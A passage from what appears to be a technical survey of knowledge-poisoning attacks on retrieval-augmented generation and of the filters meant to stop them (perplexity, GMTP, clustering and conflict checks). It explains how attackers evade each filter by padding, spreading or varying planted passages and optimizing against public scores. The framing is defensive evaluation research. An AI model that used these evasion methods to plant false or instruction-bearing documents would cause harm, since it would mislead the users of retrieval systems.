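An attacker who does need an improbable string can hide it in ordinary text. Suppose the string has 40 tokens with a mean loss of 6.0. Alone, its perplexity is exp(6.0), or about 403, and almost any filter would remove it. The attacker then adds 160 ordinary tokens with a mean loss of 3.0. The mean for the whole passage is

(40 × 6.0 + 160 × 3.0) / 200 = 3.6,

which gives a perplexity of about 37. With a threshold of 50, even 92 ordinary tokens would be enough.

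The string remains in the padded passage and still affects its embedding, but the tester has to check that the retriever still returns the passage.

### RAGuard and chunk-level scores

One answer to averaging is to score parts of a passage separately. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter of this kind called RAGuard (a benchmark and another defense share the name). It works as follows:

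1. RAGuard retrieves 15 passages instead of the usual five, so that more honest passages are available.
2. It splits each passage into two chunks and computes the mean loss of each.
3. It flags a passage if the difference between the two losses is unusually high or low, or if the larger loss is unusually high.
4. It also flags a passage that is unusually similar to the question, since attackers often copy the question to get their text retrieved.
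5. It removes every flagged passage and gives the model the best five that remain.

"Unusually" means in the most extreme 2.5% of scores from a sample of 1,000 texts in the collection. For the difference score, it means in either the highest 2.5% or the lowest 2.5%.

If the 40 improbable tokens in the padded passage all come at the beginning, the first half has a mean loss of 4.2 and the second half 3.0, a difference of 1.2 that may well stand out. But if the attacker can spread the tokens evenly, both halves have a mean loss of 3.6, so the difference is zero and the maximum is no higher than the average for the whole passage.

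Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against white-box PoisonedRAG, along with a filter that scores the whole passage and an earlier filter that scores it in windows. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Whole-passage perplexity | Windowed perplexity | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 40.7%, 69.7% | 29.2%, 20.4% | 3.8%, 2.8% |
| HotpotQA | 58.7%, 70.4% | 27.4%, 19.3% | 5.9%, 9.9% |
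| MS-MARCO | 41.6%, 39.6% | 28.5%, 19.7% | 7.6%, 3.9% |

On HotpotQA, the whole-passage filter removed 41% of the planted passages and 70% of the legitimate ones, which is worse than removing passages at random. RAGuard looks far better on all three datasets.

An inconsistency in the paper makes these results hard to rely on. RAGuard removes a passage if any of its scores is out of range, so dropping one score should never raise the false-positive rate. Yet the reported rate on NQ rose from 2.8% to 40% when Cheng and colleagues dropped the maximum-loss score, so the two figures cannot come from applying the same thresholds to the same passages.

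The similarity threshold is also puzzling because the paper sets it using random texts from the collection, and almost any passage the retriever returns is more similar to the question than 97.5% of random texts. Applied literally, the rule would remove nearly every retrieved passage. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their version on unpoisoned retrieved passages, and anyone deploying the filter would need to do something similar. Their version missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's NQ passages, and 76% after they deleted the copied question from the front of each.

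### How adaptive were RAGuard's adaptive tests?

Cheng and colleagues also report two adaptive attacks. In the first, GPT-4 wrote new planted passages from a general request that did not mention the filter or its scores. RAGuard missed 4–8% of them across five datasets. In the second, human annotators rewrote planted passages to resemble honest ones, and RAGuard missed 1–2%.

The second result suggests that the attack was weak, as when a white-box attack loses to a black-box one. RAGuard missed 3–8% of the original PoisonedRAG passages, so the people trying to evade it did worse than an attack that wasn't designed to. Neither the annotators nor GPT-4 received RAGuard's scores or learned which drafts it had rejected.

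A stronger test would include the scores in the attack objective. The evaluator can compute the detection statistic, s(P), by adding up how far each score falls outside its permitted range. An attacker with access to the collection could estimate those ranges from a sample of legitimate passages, much as the defender does.

The similarity score constrains the attacker somewhat, because a passage must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to return it but not so similar that it looks suspicious. But PoisonedRAG's misleading texts often succeeded without including a copy of the question, so an attacker can often meet both conditions.

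Kumar and Sahaym found that padding planted medical passages with real, benign prose hid them from both a perplexity filter and RAGuard's chunk scores, while padding them with the same length of shuffled words hid none.

### Attacks that make readability an objective

*Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2024) presents an attack that optimizes text for both retrieval and readability. It uses beam search, which extends several drafts one token at a time, using tokens proposed by a language model, and keeps the highest-scoring drafts. The search scores each draft on its similarity to a set of target questions and on its readability, as rated by Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker needs the retriever's embeddings but not its parameters, and has no access to the filter.

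Unlike PoisonedRAG, the attack targets whole classes of questions. One experiment tried to make a system express a strong opinion about a brand whenever a question mentioned it. The planted document reached the top five for 46% of test questions with the retriever Contriever, and for 20% and 24% with two newer retrievers. When the document reached the top five, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters produced the attacker's negative statement in 57–78% of cases and the positive one in 83–90%. The documents contained an instruction to the model, so these figures measure prompt injection rather than answers based on a false fact.

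A second experiment added short optimized endings to 20 existing misinformation documents. Contriever then returned the document in its top five for 33.5% of new questions on the topic, up from 4.5%. With the other two retrievers, the share at least roughly doubled, to 34% and 43%. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed.

To test detection, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov set each filter to catch 80% of the adversarial texts and measured how many legitimate ones it removed. They compared their attack with BEAST, an earlier method that produces low-perplexity text without checking that it is readable.

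| Attack | Honest texts removed by a perplexity filter | Honest texts removed by a GPT-4o readability filter |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 13.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 16.7% | 63.3% |

Optimizing for readability defeated the readability filter, even though the attacker optimized against a different model from the one the filter used. It had little effect on the perplexity filter, which still caught most of the attack texts if the operator accepted wrongly removing one legitimate text in six. Kim and colleagues' perplexity filter, at its own threshold, removed 55% of Adversarial Decoding passages on NQ, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS-MARCO. Perplexity is therefore a weak but not useless signal against this attack.

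### VerTox: training a model to write the passages

Language models have since let attackers skip the search for each passage. *VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with roughly 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, to write planted documents. Each model received a question and an honest document that answered it. Its reward rose when the new document outranked the honest one in a stand-in retriever and when it contradicted the honest one. The reward fell when the model copied the question or wrote a document of very different length.

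The reward did not include perplexity, so the documents are fluent only because a language model writes them. Their average perplexity was 12–32, depending on the model and dataset, compared with about 6,080–10,494 for HotFlip under the same scoring model. A perplexity filter would probably miss most of these documents, but nobody has measured that yet. The penalty for copying the question also removes the signal that RAGuard's similarity score is meant to detect, though Huang and colleagues did not run RAGuard or any other filter.

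The reported success rate of 98–100% counts an attack as successful whenever the planted document outranks the lowest-ranked relevant document, so it does not measure the effect on the final answer. A stricter measure is how often the planted document ranked first. With the retriever used in training, it ranked first for 69–84% of questions. With five other ranking systems, including a commercial embedding model from Cohere, the averages ranged from 58% to 89%.

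Huang and colleagues measured answer accuracy on 100 questions. With up to ten honest passages, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B both reached 70%. With planted documents in the ranking, accuracy stayed near 30% however many passages the models received. The test measures lost accuracy, not the attacker's control over answers, because VerTox does not let the attacker choose a particular false answer.

### GMTP: looking only at the tokens that matter for retrieval

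Kim and colleagues designed their own detector, gradient-based masked-token probability (GMTP), to avoid the averaging effect. It ignores most of the passage and examines the tokens that contribute most to its similarity with the question:

1. GMTP computes the gradient of the similarity score for each token and selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients.
2. It hides each of these in turn and asks BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, how likely the original token is in that place.
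3. It averages the five lowest probabilities.
4. It removes the passage if the average is less than a tenth of the typical value for relevant passages.

Ordinary padding does not directly raise this score, because GMTP does not average over the padding. GMTP requires the retriever's gradients, so a defender cannot use it with retrievers available only through a commercial service.

Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on white-box PoisonedRAG, Adversarial Decoding and Phantom, a gradient-based attack that activates when a question contains a certain word. With DPR, a common retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the planted passages on all three datasets. BERT gave the suspicious tokens in planted passages an average probability below 0.1%, compared with 14–34% for those in legitimate passages. On NQ, GMTP reduced PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 3.5%.

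The filter also removed useful passages. Without an attack, nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, fell by about a quarter to a third on MS-MARCO. Clean accuracy fell less, by 2 to 6 percentage points.

The result on Adversarial Decoding is impressive because that attack was designed to produce readable text. But the attack optimized readability for the passage as a whole, and none of the three attackers knew about GMTP. An adaptive attacker could add BERT's probabilities for the selected tokens to the attack's objective. BERT and many retrievers are public, so the attacker could compute GMTP's score exactly.

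A simpler gap is that all three attacks optimize text for retrieval. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss naturally written false documents, which they did not test. They argue, correctly, that an attacker cannot be sure the retriever will return such a document, but PoisonedRAG's false texts often reached the model even without the part added to aid retrieval. The test also omits PoisonedRAG's black-box version, which only adds the question, in plain English, to the false text.

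### FilterRAG: counting words from the question and answer

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked for a pattern that fluent planted passages might share. An attacker wants a passage to match the question and support one answer, so it may repeat words from both. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage alone. It then finds the words in the passage that are close in meaning to a word in the question or that answer, and computes

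word density = total occurrences of those words / number of different words in the passage.

FilterRAG removes passages with a density of 0.2 or more. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, gives this density and three other measurements, including perplexity, to a trained classifier.

The score can lead FilterRAG to remove good evidence. The sentence "The Halden Street Bridge opened in 1931" has seven different words, and at least five of them match the question or the answer. Its density is therefore at least 0.71, so FilterRAG would remove it, even though it is the clearest legitimate passage in the collection. A long history of the bridge that mentions the date once would be much less likely to be removed.

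Edemacu and colleagues tested both versions on black-box and white-box PoisonedRAG. In the black-box test with GPT-4, FilterRAG cut the ASR from 87% to 3% on NQ and from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO, while accuracy stayed within two percentage points of that of the system without an attack. However, the setting was artificial because the researchers gave every question two planted and two clean passages, and kept two after filtering. They also trained the classifier on planted texts of the same kind as those in the test.

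The threshold leaves little margin for error. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, the results were:

| Density threshold | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 28% |

No attacker in these tests knew of the filter, and Edemacu and colleagues did not test other poisoning attacks. An obvious adaptive attack would exploit the same weakness that perplexity filters have. If a planted passage has 60 different words and 18 occurrences of matching ones, its density is 0.30. Adding 40 new, unrelated words lowers the density to 0.18, so the passage would get through if the retriever still returned it.

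### What these filters cost an attacker

Text filters force attackers to give up some methods. Perplexity filters stop unpadded gibberish, and GMTP stopped every optimized attack in its tests. Making documents readable can also lower an attacker's success rate. With Contriever, the more readable documents from Adversarial Decoding reached the top five for 46% of questions, compared with 53% for BEAST's.

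The attack methods that perplexity filters block are often the slower ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, HotFlip took 8 to 9 minutes per document, while a trained VerTox model took at most 1.4 seconds and prompting an 8-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds. An attacker targeting a specific question can therefore produce fluent text faster than gibberish.

A text filter may still be worth running as a first check if it removes few honest passages from the operator's own collection. The evaluator should test it with fluent false passages that do not copy the question, then let the attacker optimize against its score. Passing both tests would show that the filter is hard to evade, but not that the passages it keeps are true. Perplexity, masked-token probability and word density describe how a passage is written, and an honest author can get a date wrong in a well-written passage.

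## Testing filters that look for clusters of similar passages

A single fluent false passage is hard for a text filter to detect, but several written for the same question may be recognizable as a group. The attacker usually generates them all with one language model and the same prompt, to support the same false answer, and often copies the question into each one. Honest passages come from different writers with different purposes, so they tend to have less in common.

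Measurements on published attacks support this. On MS-MARCO, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between honest ones. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the planted passages were on average closer to each other than to the honest ones.

However, the attackers in these measurements had no reason to vary their passages. The filters also work only when legitimate passages differ from each other, so they can fail when twenty websites reprint the same news story.

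### How the filters find a group

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, proposed a defense whose first stage compares embeddings. K-means, a standard clustering method, divides the retrieved passages into two groups so that passages lie close to the center of their own group. The filter then checks how similar the passages in a group are, using cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.85 and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.25. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The filter removes a group whose passages are similar by both measures, because they were probably planted.

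The filter needs the word-overlap check because K-means always returns two groups, even when nobody has planted anything. In tests on clean collections, the first stage removed about half of the legitimate passages without the check. With it, the stage removed 15% on NQ, 18% on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO.

The stage works very well against the standard attack. When the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, the stage cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B on NQ from 98% to 6%. Accuracy was 67%, close to the 70% the model reached without retrieval, because removing the planted passages left it with almost no retrieved text.

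RAGDefender, the filter introduced in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted and then chooses which ones to remove. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It divides the passages into two clusters by repeatedly merging the closest ones.
2. It finds the five most characteristic words in the retrieved set and counts the passages that contain at least three of them.
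3. If more than half of the passages do, it assumes that the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise it assumes that the smaller one is. The size of that cluster is the estimate, N.
4. It lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the pairs it belongs to, and removes the N passages with the highest scores.

N passages form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if the planted passages are the most alike, their pairs fill the list. For questions that need several passages, RAGDefender sets N without clustering, by counting the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the typical values for the set.

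When each NQ question had 20 planted passages and five honest ones, RAGDefender estimated on average that 21.4 passages were planted, and it caught 94% of the 20 that were. At the same ratio, it cut the ASR against Gemini from 89% to 2%. But the result depends on the rest of the system. In BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search, with six planted passages for each honest one, the average ASR over three datasets fell only from 90% to 62%.

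Each of the two clusters contains at least one passage, so N is never zero. RAGDefender therefore removes at least one passage for every single-passage question, even from a clean collection. On NQ without an attack, accuracy fell by only 2% with Gemini and did not change with the other models.

GuardRAG avoids this by removing a group only if it finds one that is large and tight enough:

1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.
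2. It measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbor, sorts these distances, and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The middle of that gap becomes the clustering threshold for this question. If the threshold exceeds 0.702, GuardRAG forms no clusters.
3. It merges passages and clusters as long as the average distance between them is below the threshold.
4. Among clusters of three or more passages, it removes the one with the highest suspicion score, which is relevance to the question × log(size + 1) ÷ average distance from the cluster's center.

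The limit of 0.702 is 80% of the average distance between honest passages retrieved for a sample of 300 questions. Against five black-box PoisonedRAG passages, GuardRAG reduced the average ASR across six models to 1% on NQ, 4% on HotpotQA and 8% on MS-MARCO. It also removed 3–10% of the honest passages.

### Near-identical and varied passages on the bridge question

Suppose an attacker has a model write five short passages that give 1947 as the year the Halden Street Bridge opened. All five enter the top ten, leaving room for five honest passages. Two of those give 1931, and three are about other subjects. Any two planted passages have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.60.

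All three filters catch this attack:

- TrustRAG's K-means step puts the five planted passages in one group. Their similarity is above 0.85 and they share much of their wording, so the filter removes them.
- RAGDefender estimates N = 5 and lists the ten most similar pairs, all of them planted. Each planted passage belongs to four of these pairs and scores 4 × 0.95² = 3.61, while the honest passages score zero.
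- GuardRAG converts a similarity of c into a distance of √(2 − 2c), which gives 0.32 for planted pairs and 0.89 for the rest. The threshold falls halfway between, at about 0.61, and only the planted passages form a cluster.

Making the planted passages more alike could help the attacker against GuardRAG. If their similarities were above 0.98, GuardRAG's first step would delete four and keep one. The remaining passage would then belong to no cluster, so GuardRAG would leave it in place.

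Now suppose the attacker gives each passage a different subject, such as the bridge's cost, its engineer or a bus route that crosses it, and mentions 1947 once in each. The planted passages then have similarities of 0.60 to 0.65, like the honest ones. K-means still makes two groups, but it may split the passages by subject, so that planted and honest passages are mixed. The wording overlaps too little for TrustRAG to remove either group. In GuardRAG, the nearest-neighbor distances are all between 0.84 and 0.89, so the threshold exceeds 0.702 and no clusters form.

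RAGDefender still has to remove at least one passage. If the two passages that give 1931 describe the opening in similar words, they may be the closest pair in the set, and the filter may remove the evidence for the correct answer. In all three cases, more 1947 passages than 1931 passages can reach the model.

### What happened when testers varied the passages

This variety may make the planted passages less likely to be retrieved, since a passage about a bus route is further from a question about the opening year. Zhou and colleagues measured both effects. They planted five passages per question and compared versions that differed in meaning, logic and style against the original PoisonedRAG texts, both with and without a copy of the question. Each cell gives the share of planted passages that reached the top five, then the share left after TrustRAG's first stage.

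| Dataset | Original, with question | Original, without question | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 96%, 1% | 48%, 10% | 29%, 22% |
| HotpotQA | 100%, 0% | 99%, 1% | 88%, 50% |
| MS-MARCO | 89%, 2% | 36%, 7% | 20%, 17% |

The filter removed only a quarter of the varied passages that reached it on NQ, and an even smaller share on MS-MARCO. But the retriever had already excluded most of the varied passages on those two datasets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly write passages that are both retrieved and kept by the filter. The HotpotQA results weaken that conclusion, because half of the varied passages there were both retrieved and kept. After the full defense, which also checks passages against the model's memory, the attack success rate on HotpotQA was 18% for the varied passages, compared with 4% for the original ones.

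RAGDefender's designers ran adaptive tests on MS-MARCO with two planted passages for each honest one. When the attacker minimized the similarity between planted passages, the filter cut the ASR from 97% to 15%. With the filter in place, the ASR was 12% when the attacker replaced words with synonyms and 8% when the attacker paraphrased. The designers suggest that planted passages must keep certain key terms to stay relevant, so RAGDefender's word count still finds them. They acknowledge that planted passages are not guaranteed to cluster, and leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

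The tests of GuardRAG show how much the choice of adaptive attack matters. In the first, Jiao and colleagues divided five planted passages into two groups with different meanings, one of three passages and one of two. The ASR was 76% without GuardRAG and 6% with it. GuardRAG removed 99% of the planted passages, although it removes only one cluster per question. The two groups must therefore nearly always have merged into one cluster, so the attack failed to create the situation it was meant to test. A better test would plant two well-separated groups of three, because GuardRAG would have to leave one of them in place.

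In the second test, the attacker generated 15 candidate passages and used GuardRAG's feedback to select the five that were least concentrated but still likely to be retrieved. The ASR fell only from 77% to 23%. The filter missed 28% of the planted passages, and accuracy was 64%, compared with 88% in the first test. At least three planted passages still entered the top ten for 93% of the questions, so spreading them out did little to prevent their retrieval. This attacker could choose among drafts but could not rewrite them in response to the feedback, so 23% is a lower bound on the ASR for an attacker who could.

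### CamoDocs: optimizing passages to be dissimilar

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that makes dissimilarity an explicit objective. The attacker plants ten passages per question and needs no access to the retriever, the answering model or the filter.

A language model first writes both honest and false drafts about the question. The attack cuts these into pieces and joins each false piece to an honest one, without adding a copy of the question. Before joining them, it replaces some words in the honest pieces to increase the dispersion

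L = (1/n) · Σ ‖eⱼ − c‖,

where n is the number of planted passages, eⱼ is the embedding of the honest piece in passage j, and c is the average of these embeddings. A larger L means that the pieces lie further apart. The attack computes L with a public encoder that stands in for the ones in the target system. It leaves the false pieces alone so that the false claim survives, and it prefers replacement words that a small language model finds plausible.

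Retrieval limits how far the passages can spread. If q is the question's embedding and c is now the average embedding of the finished passages, then

mean of ‖eⱼ − q‖² = mean of ‖eⱼ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖².

The last term cannot be negative, so the passages' mean squared distance from their own center is at most their mean squared distance from the question. Passages that all lie very close to the question must also lie close to each other.

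This limit still leaves the attacker plenty of room to vary the passages. Suppose five planted passages each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the question. Geometrically, their average similarity to each other could be as low as 0.55, far below TrustRAG's threshold of 0.85, though real text may not reach that minimum. The limit also applies only if the filter uses the same encoder as the retriever.

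Jung and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version against TrustRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The false drafts alone had an ASR of 9%. Adding honest text and cutting the drafts into pieces raised this to 12%, and replacing words to optimize the dispersion raised it to 29%. Replacing words at random raised it only to 16%, so most of the gain came from choosing the words well.

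The replaced words make the passages harder to read. Even with the preference for plausible words, the passages had an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, so a perplexity filter might catch many CamoDocs passages that a cluster filter misses.

### How CamoDocs did against seven defenses

Jung and colleagues tested seven defenses, including a simple one of their own. Their query detection compares the user's question with every stretch of equal length in a passage and removes the passage if any stretch is more than 80% similar. The other six were:

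- Divide-and-Vote, which answers from each passage separately and takes a majority vote
- the voting scheme RobustRAG
- Isolation Forest, which removes the two passages out of five with the most unusual embeddings
- a language model that judges each passage
- a reranker that chooses five passages from the top 100
- TrustRAG

The table gives the ASR on HotpotQA, with ten planted passages per question for both attacks.

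| Defense | GPT-5.4-mini: PoisonedRAG | GPT-5.4-mini: CamoDocs | Claude Haiku 4.5: PoisonedRAG | Claude Haiku 4.5: CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | 9.2% | 75.5% | 1.9% | 72.2% |
| Divide-and-Vote | 60.4% | 69.4% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| RobustRAG | 52.4% | 61.3% | 47.3% | 56.2% |
| Isolation Forest | 62.2% | 75.7% | 61.2% | 72.2% |
| Language-model filter | 62.8% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
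| Reranker | 61.3% | 56.8% | 62.5% | 45.3% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Average | 44.84% | 61.80% | 42.59% | 55.09% |

Ten planted passages can fill all five places in the context, so the voting schemes were unlikely to work. RobustRAG assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted. Isolation Forest can also fail, because it removes unusual passages, and when most of the context is planted, the unusual passage may be the genuine one.

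The averages overstate how much CamoDocs improves on PoisonedRAG. About half of its lead on GPT-5.4-mini comes from query detection alone, which catches PoisonedRAG because its passages copy the question. HotpotQA also favors CamoDocs, since false passages there are nearly always retrieved even without a copy of the question. On NQ and MS-MARCO, CamoDocs had a lower average ASR than PoisonedRAG on three open models. The averages were 32–35% compared with 42–46% on NQ, and 25–26% compared with 43–45% on MS-MARCO.

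Retrieval probably explains most of this difference. When Jung and colleagues added the question to the CamoDocs passages, the average on MS-MARCO with Qwen3-8B rose from 25% to 50%, even though query detection then caught the attack. The average also varied with the retriever. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it was 61% with Contriever and 41% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

Query detection is worth having. It kept the ASR of every attack that copied the question below 12%, and it barely affected clean accuracy on NQ and HotpotQA. On MS-MARCO, clean accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, perhaps because web pages more often contain the questions people type. It could fall much more on collections of frequently asked questions. A paraphrased question can evade the text comparison, but a language model that looked for paraphrases held the ASR of those attacks to 6–8%. Neither version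 can detect a passage that omits the question.

TrustRAG was the strongest defense in nearly all of these tests. It still lowered CamoDocs' success considerably, to 23–29% on HotpotQA with the open models and 9–11% on NQ. It helped less on MS-MARCO, where the ASR was 16–21%, compared with 20–36% for the other defenses. The attack never queried TrustRAG or used its output, so these figures are again lower bounds.

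Replacing K-means with DBSCAN, which forms clusters only where passages are densely packed, weakened the defense. DBSCAN left at least 95% of the passages out of any cluster, and the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 29% to 37–39%.

### When honest passages resemble each other

TrustRAG can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a dataset of questions about invented news events, which a model cannot answer from memory. With no malicious documents planted, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%. The model's accuracy without any documents was 3.28%, so the filter eliminated most of the improvement from retrieval.

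NeoQA is probably hard for this kind of filter. It has only 1,440 articles, which a language model wrote about 12 fictional storylines, so legitimate articles about the same events share an author and much of their vocabulary, just as planted passages do. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed 13% of the documents and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. But the model could answer 37% of those questions without retrieval, so accuracy on HotpotQA would not reflect much of the damage even if the filter removed more documents.

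Jung and colleagues tried ten cosine thresholds between 0.10 and 0.99 on NeoQA, and clean accuracy never exceeded 13%. Even at 0.99, the filter removed 64% of the documents. That many legitimate articles are unlikely to have been almost identical, so evidently the removals don't depend on the threshold alone. Zhou and colleagues mention that without the word-overlap check, the K-means step removes whichever group is tighter. Articles by one author about one event may share enough wording to trigger that check.

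Shared wording may also explain why the same stage removed so many legitimate passages from Kumar and Sahaym's financial documents, since company filings repeat a lot of standard text.

GuardRAG has a milder form of the problem. When Jiao and colleagues added copies of correct passages to a clean collection, accuracy stayed at 90%, because GuardRAG's first step deletes near-duplicates. When they added paraphrases, which that step doesn't delete, the filter removed 36% of the legitimate passages and accuracy fell to 72%.

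In one example, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five planted passages gave the wrong county and four legitimate ones gave the right one. All nine were about the same town, so they formed a single cluster, which GuardRAG removed. Only an irrelevant apartment listing remained. The model still gave the right county, presumably from its training, so a test that counted only correct answers would have recorded a success.

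Before running any attack, an operator can measure how many legitimate passages the filter removes by running ordinary questions through it and counting the removals. Some of the questions should be ones the model cannot answer without the documents.

### One planted passage

When an attacker plants only one passage, the filters have no group to find, and what they do instead depends on their rules.

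GuardRAG removes only clusters of three or more passages, so it leaves one or two planted passages in place unless they cluster with honest ones. *InceptionRAG*, which plants two passages among ten, would fall below this minimum without any change. RAGDefender's rule for single-passage questions is less predictable. If it correctly estimates N = 1, it finds the most similar pair of passages and removes one of them arbitrarily, since both have the same score. If the planted passage differs from the rest, both passages in that pair are honest.

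TrustRAG's first stage is designed to keep a lone planted passage, because K-means may group it with honest passages that would be removed along with it. The word-overlap check usually finds little shared text in such a group, so the group is kept. With one planted passage among five on NQ, the stage kept 86% of the honest passages, compared with 55% without the check, but detected almost none of the planted ones. The second stage, which compares the passages with what the model learned in training, is meant to handle the planted passages that remain.

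With Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR for a single passage was 73% without a defense, 50% after the first stage and 9% after both. The first drop is surprising for a stage that detects so little, and other differences between the two systems may explain it. The second drop comes from the model's memory, which would not help with invented events like those in NeoQA or with an organization's private documents.

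Planting more passages can weaken an attack against a cluster filter. Jung and colleagues tested CorruptRAG, which normally plants one passage per question, against TrustRAG on HotpotQA. With one planted passage, the attack success rate (ASR) was 30%, about the same as with ten CamoDocs passages. With ten, the CorruptRAG passages formed a cluster and the ASR fell to 8%. A test of a cluster filter should start with a single planted passage and add more one at a time, because these filters do best at the usual setting of five or ten.

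## Testing checks for contradiction between passages and with the model's memory

A single planted passage forms no group for a cluster filter to detect, but it must still contradict either the legitimate passages or the model's memory (what the model learned in training and can state without documents). Agreement checks, or conflict-based defenses, look for these contradictions and then choose which side to accept. This is difficult because a genuine correction also contradicts older sources.

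### What counts as a conflict, and which side wins

Discern-and-Answer, an early defense from *Why So Gullible?* (2023), handles conflicts between retrieved passages. A discriminator, either a trained classifier or a prompted language model, predicts which passages are false, and the model uses those predictions when it answers. The answer follows the passages the discriminator accepts, so the defense can be no better than the discriminator's ability to recognize false ones.

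Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, treat the model's memory as one more source:

1. The model writes a short passage about the question from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. It reads this passage together with the retrieved ones, each labeled as memory or external.
3. It sorts them into groups that agree and sets irrelevant passages aside. Groups that support different answers are in conflict.
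4. It proposes an answer from each group and chooses the most reliable one.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the criteria for the last step: the type of source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's own confidence. Neither memory nor the documents automatically take priority. In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Its memory and one retrieved passage gave the wrong actor, while four retrieved passages gave the right one. The model chose the answer supported by four passages, with a stated confidence of 95%, compared with 25% for the other answer. The same criteria would help an attacker who planted four passages that agree.

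TrustRAG's second stage, which follows its clustering filter, is similar. The model first writes a passage from memory in under 50 words or states that it doesn't know. It then combines this text with the remaining passages, under instructions to leave out any that dictate an answer, are irrelevant or conflict with the rest. Finally, it compares the result with its own memory and gives the best answer it can. The final prompt favors memory because its only warning is that the external information may be untrustworthy, but no fixed rule decides between the two.

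In *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model extracts each passage's main entities, the relations between them and the passage's purpose. The defense first removes passages that both a cluster filter and a comparison with ten verified documents flag as suspicious. The model then checks each remaining passage against the question, the other passages and its own memory. It answers only from passages it judges trustworthy, so a conflict with any of the three can eliminate a passage.

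In the last three defenses, a language model following a prompt makes the decision. An attacker has no simple score to minimize with gradients, but the prompts are public, so the attacker can run them on an open model and revise a passage until that model accepts it.

### Results against attacks that ignore the check

Wang and colleagues tested Astute RAG on ordinary retrieval errors, not on attacks. Zhou and colleagues later ran it against PoisonedRAG on NQ, with Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved passages. The attack success rate was 11% with one planted passage and 29% with five, compared with 73% and 98% without a defense.

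Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of TrustRAG to see what each contributed. With one planted passage per question, removing the model's memory raised the ASR from 18% to 32% on HotpotQA and from 11% to 35% on MS-MARCO. Removing the whole second stage raised the ASR to 47% on both. Memory therefore provides a good part of the protection, but comparing the passages also helps.

Without the clustering filter, TrustRAG's second stage becomes less effective as the attacker plants more passages. On MS-MARCO, the attack success rate rose from 11% with one planted passage to 32% with two and 47% with five. TrustRAG's low attack success rates against five ordinary PoisonedRAG passages therefore depend heavily on the clustering filter, which an attacker can evade by varying the text.

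The protection also depends on the model's size. With one planted passage on MS-MARCO, the ASR against the full defense was 26% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 20% with 3 billion, 11% with 8 billion and 9% with 70 billion. Larger models know more facts and also follow complicated instructions better, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

Si and colleagues report that SeCon-RAG lowered the ASR with one planted passage from 16–66% without a defense to 0–22%, across five models and three datasets. They too found that the second stage matters, since removing it raised the ASR from 8% to 56% with five planted passages on HotpotQA. They tested only PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection attack, neither of which was adapted to SeCon-RAG.

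These benchmarks suit a defense that relies on the model's memory. The models that Zhou and colleagues used could answer 38–80% of the questions without any documents. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG with Mistral-Nemo was 78% accurate on a clean collection and still 75% accurate when about 99% of the retrieved passages were planted. The genuine documents apparently added little, so the test could hardly have shown how much accuracy a defense loses by ignoring them.

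*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* introduces a harder test, the RAMDocs dataset. Its questions are about different entities that share a name, so two passages can disagree and both be right. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.8% without retrieval and 32.6% with it. Astute RAG scored 31.8%, no better than undefended retrieval, while TrustRAG scored 39.6%. TrustRAG can evidently help even where the model's memory contributes little, but it still failed on about 60% of the questions.

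### Presenting a false claim as a correction

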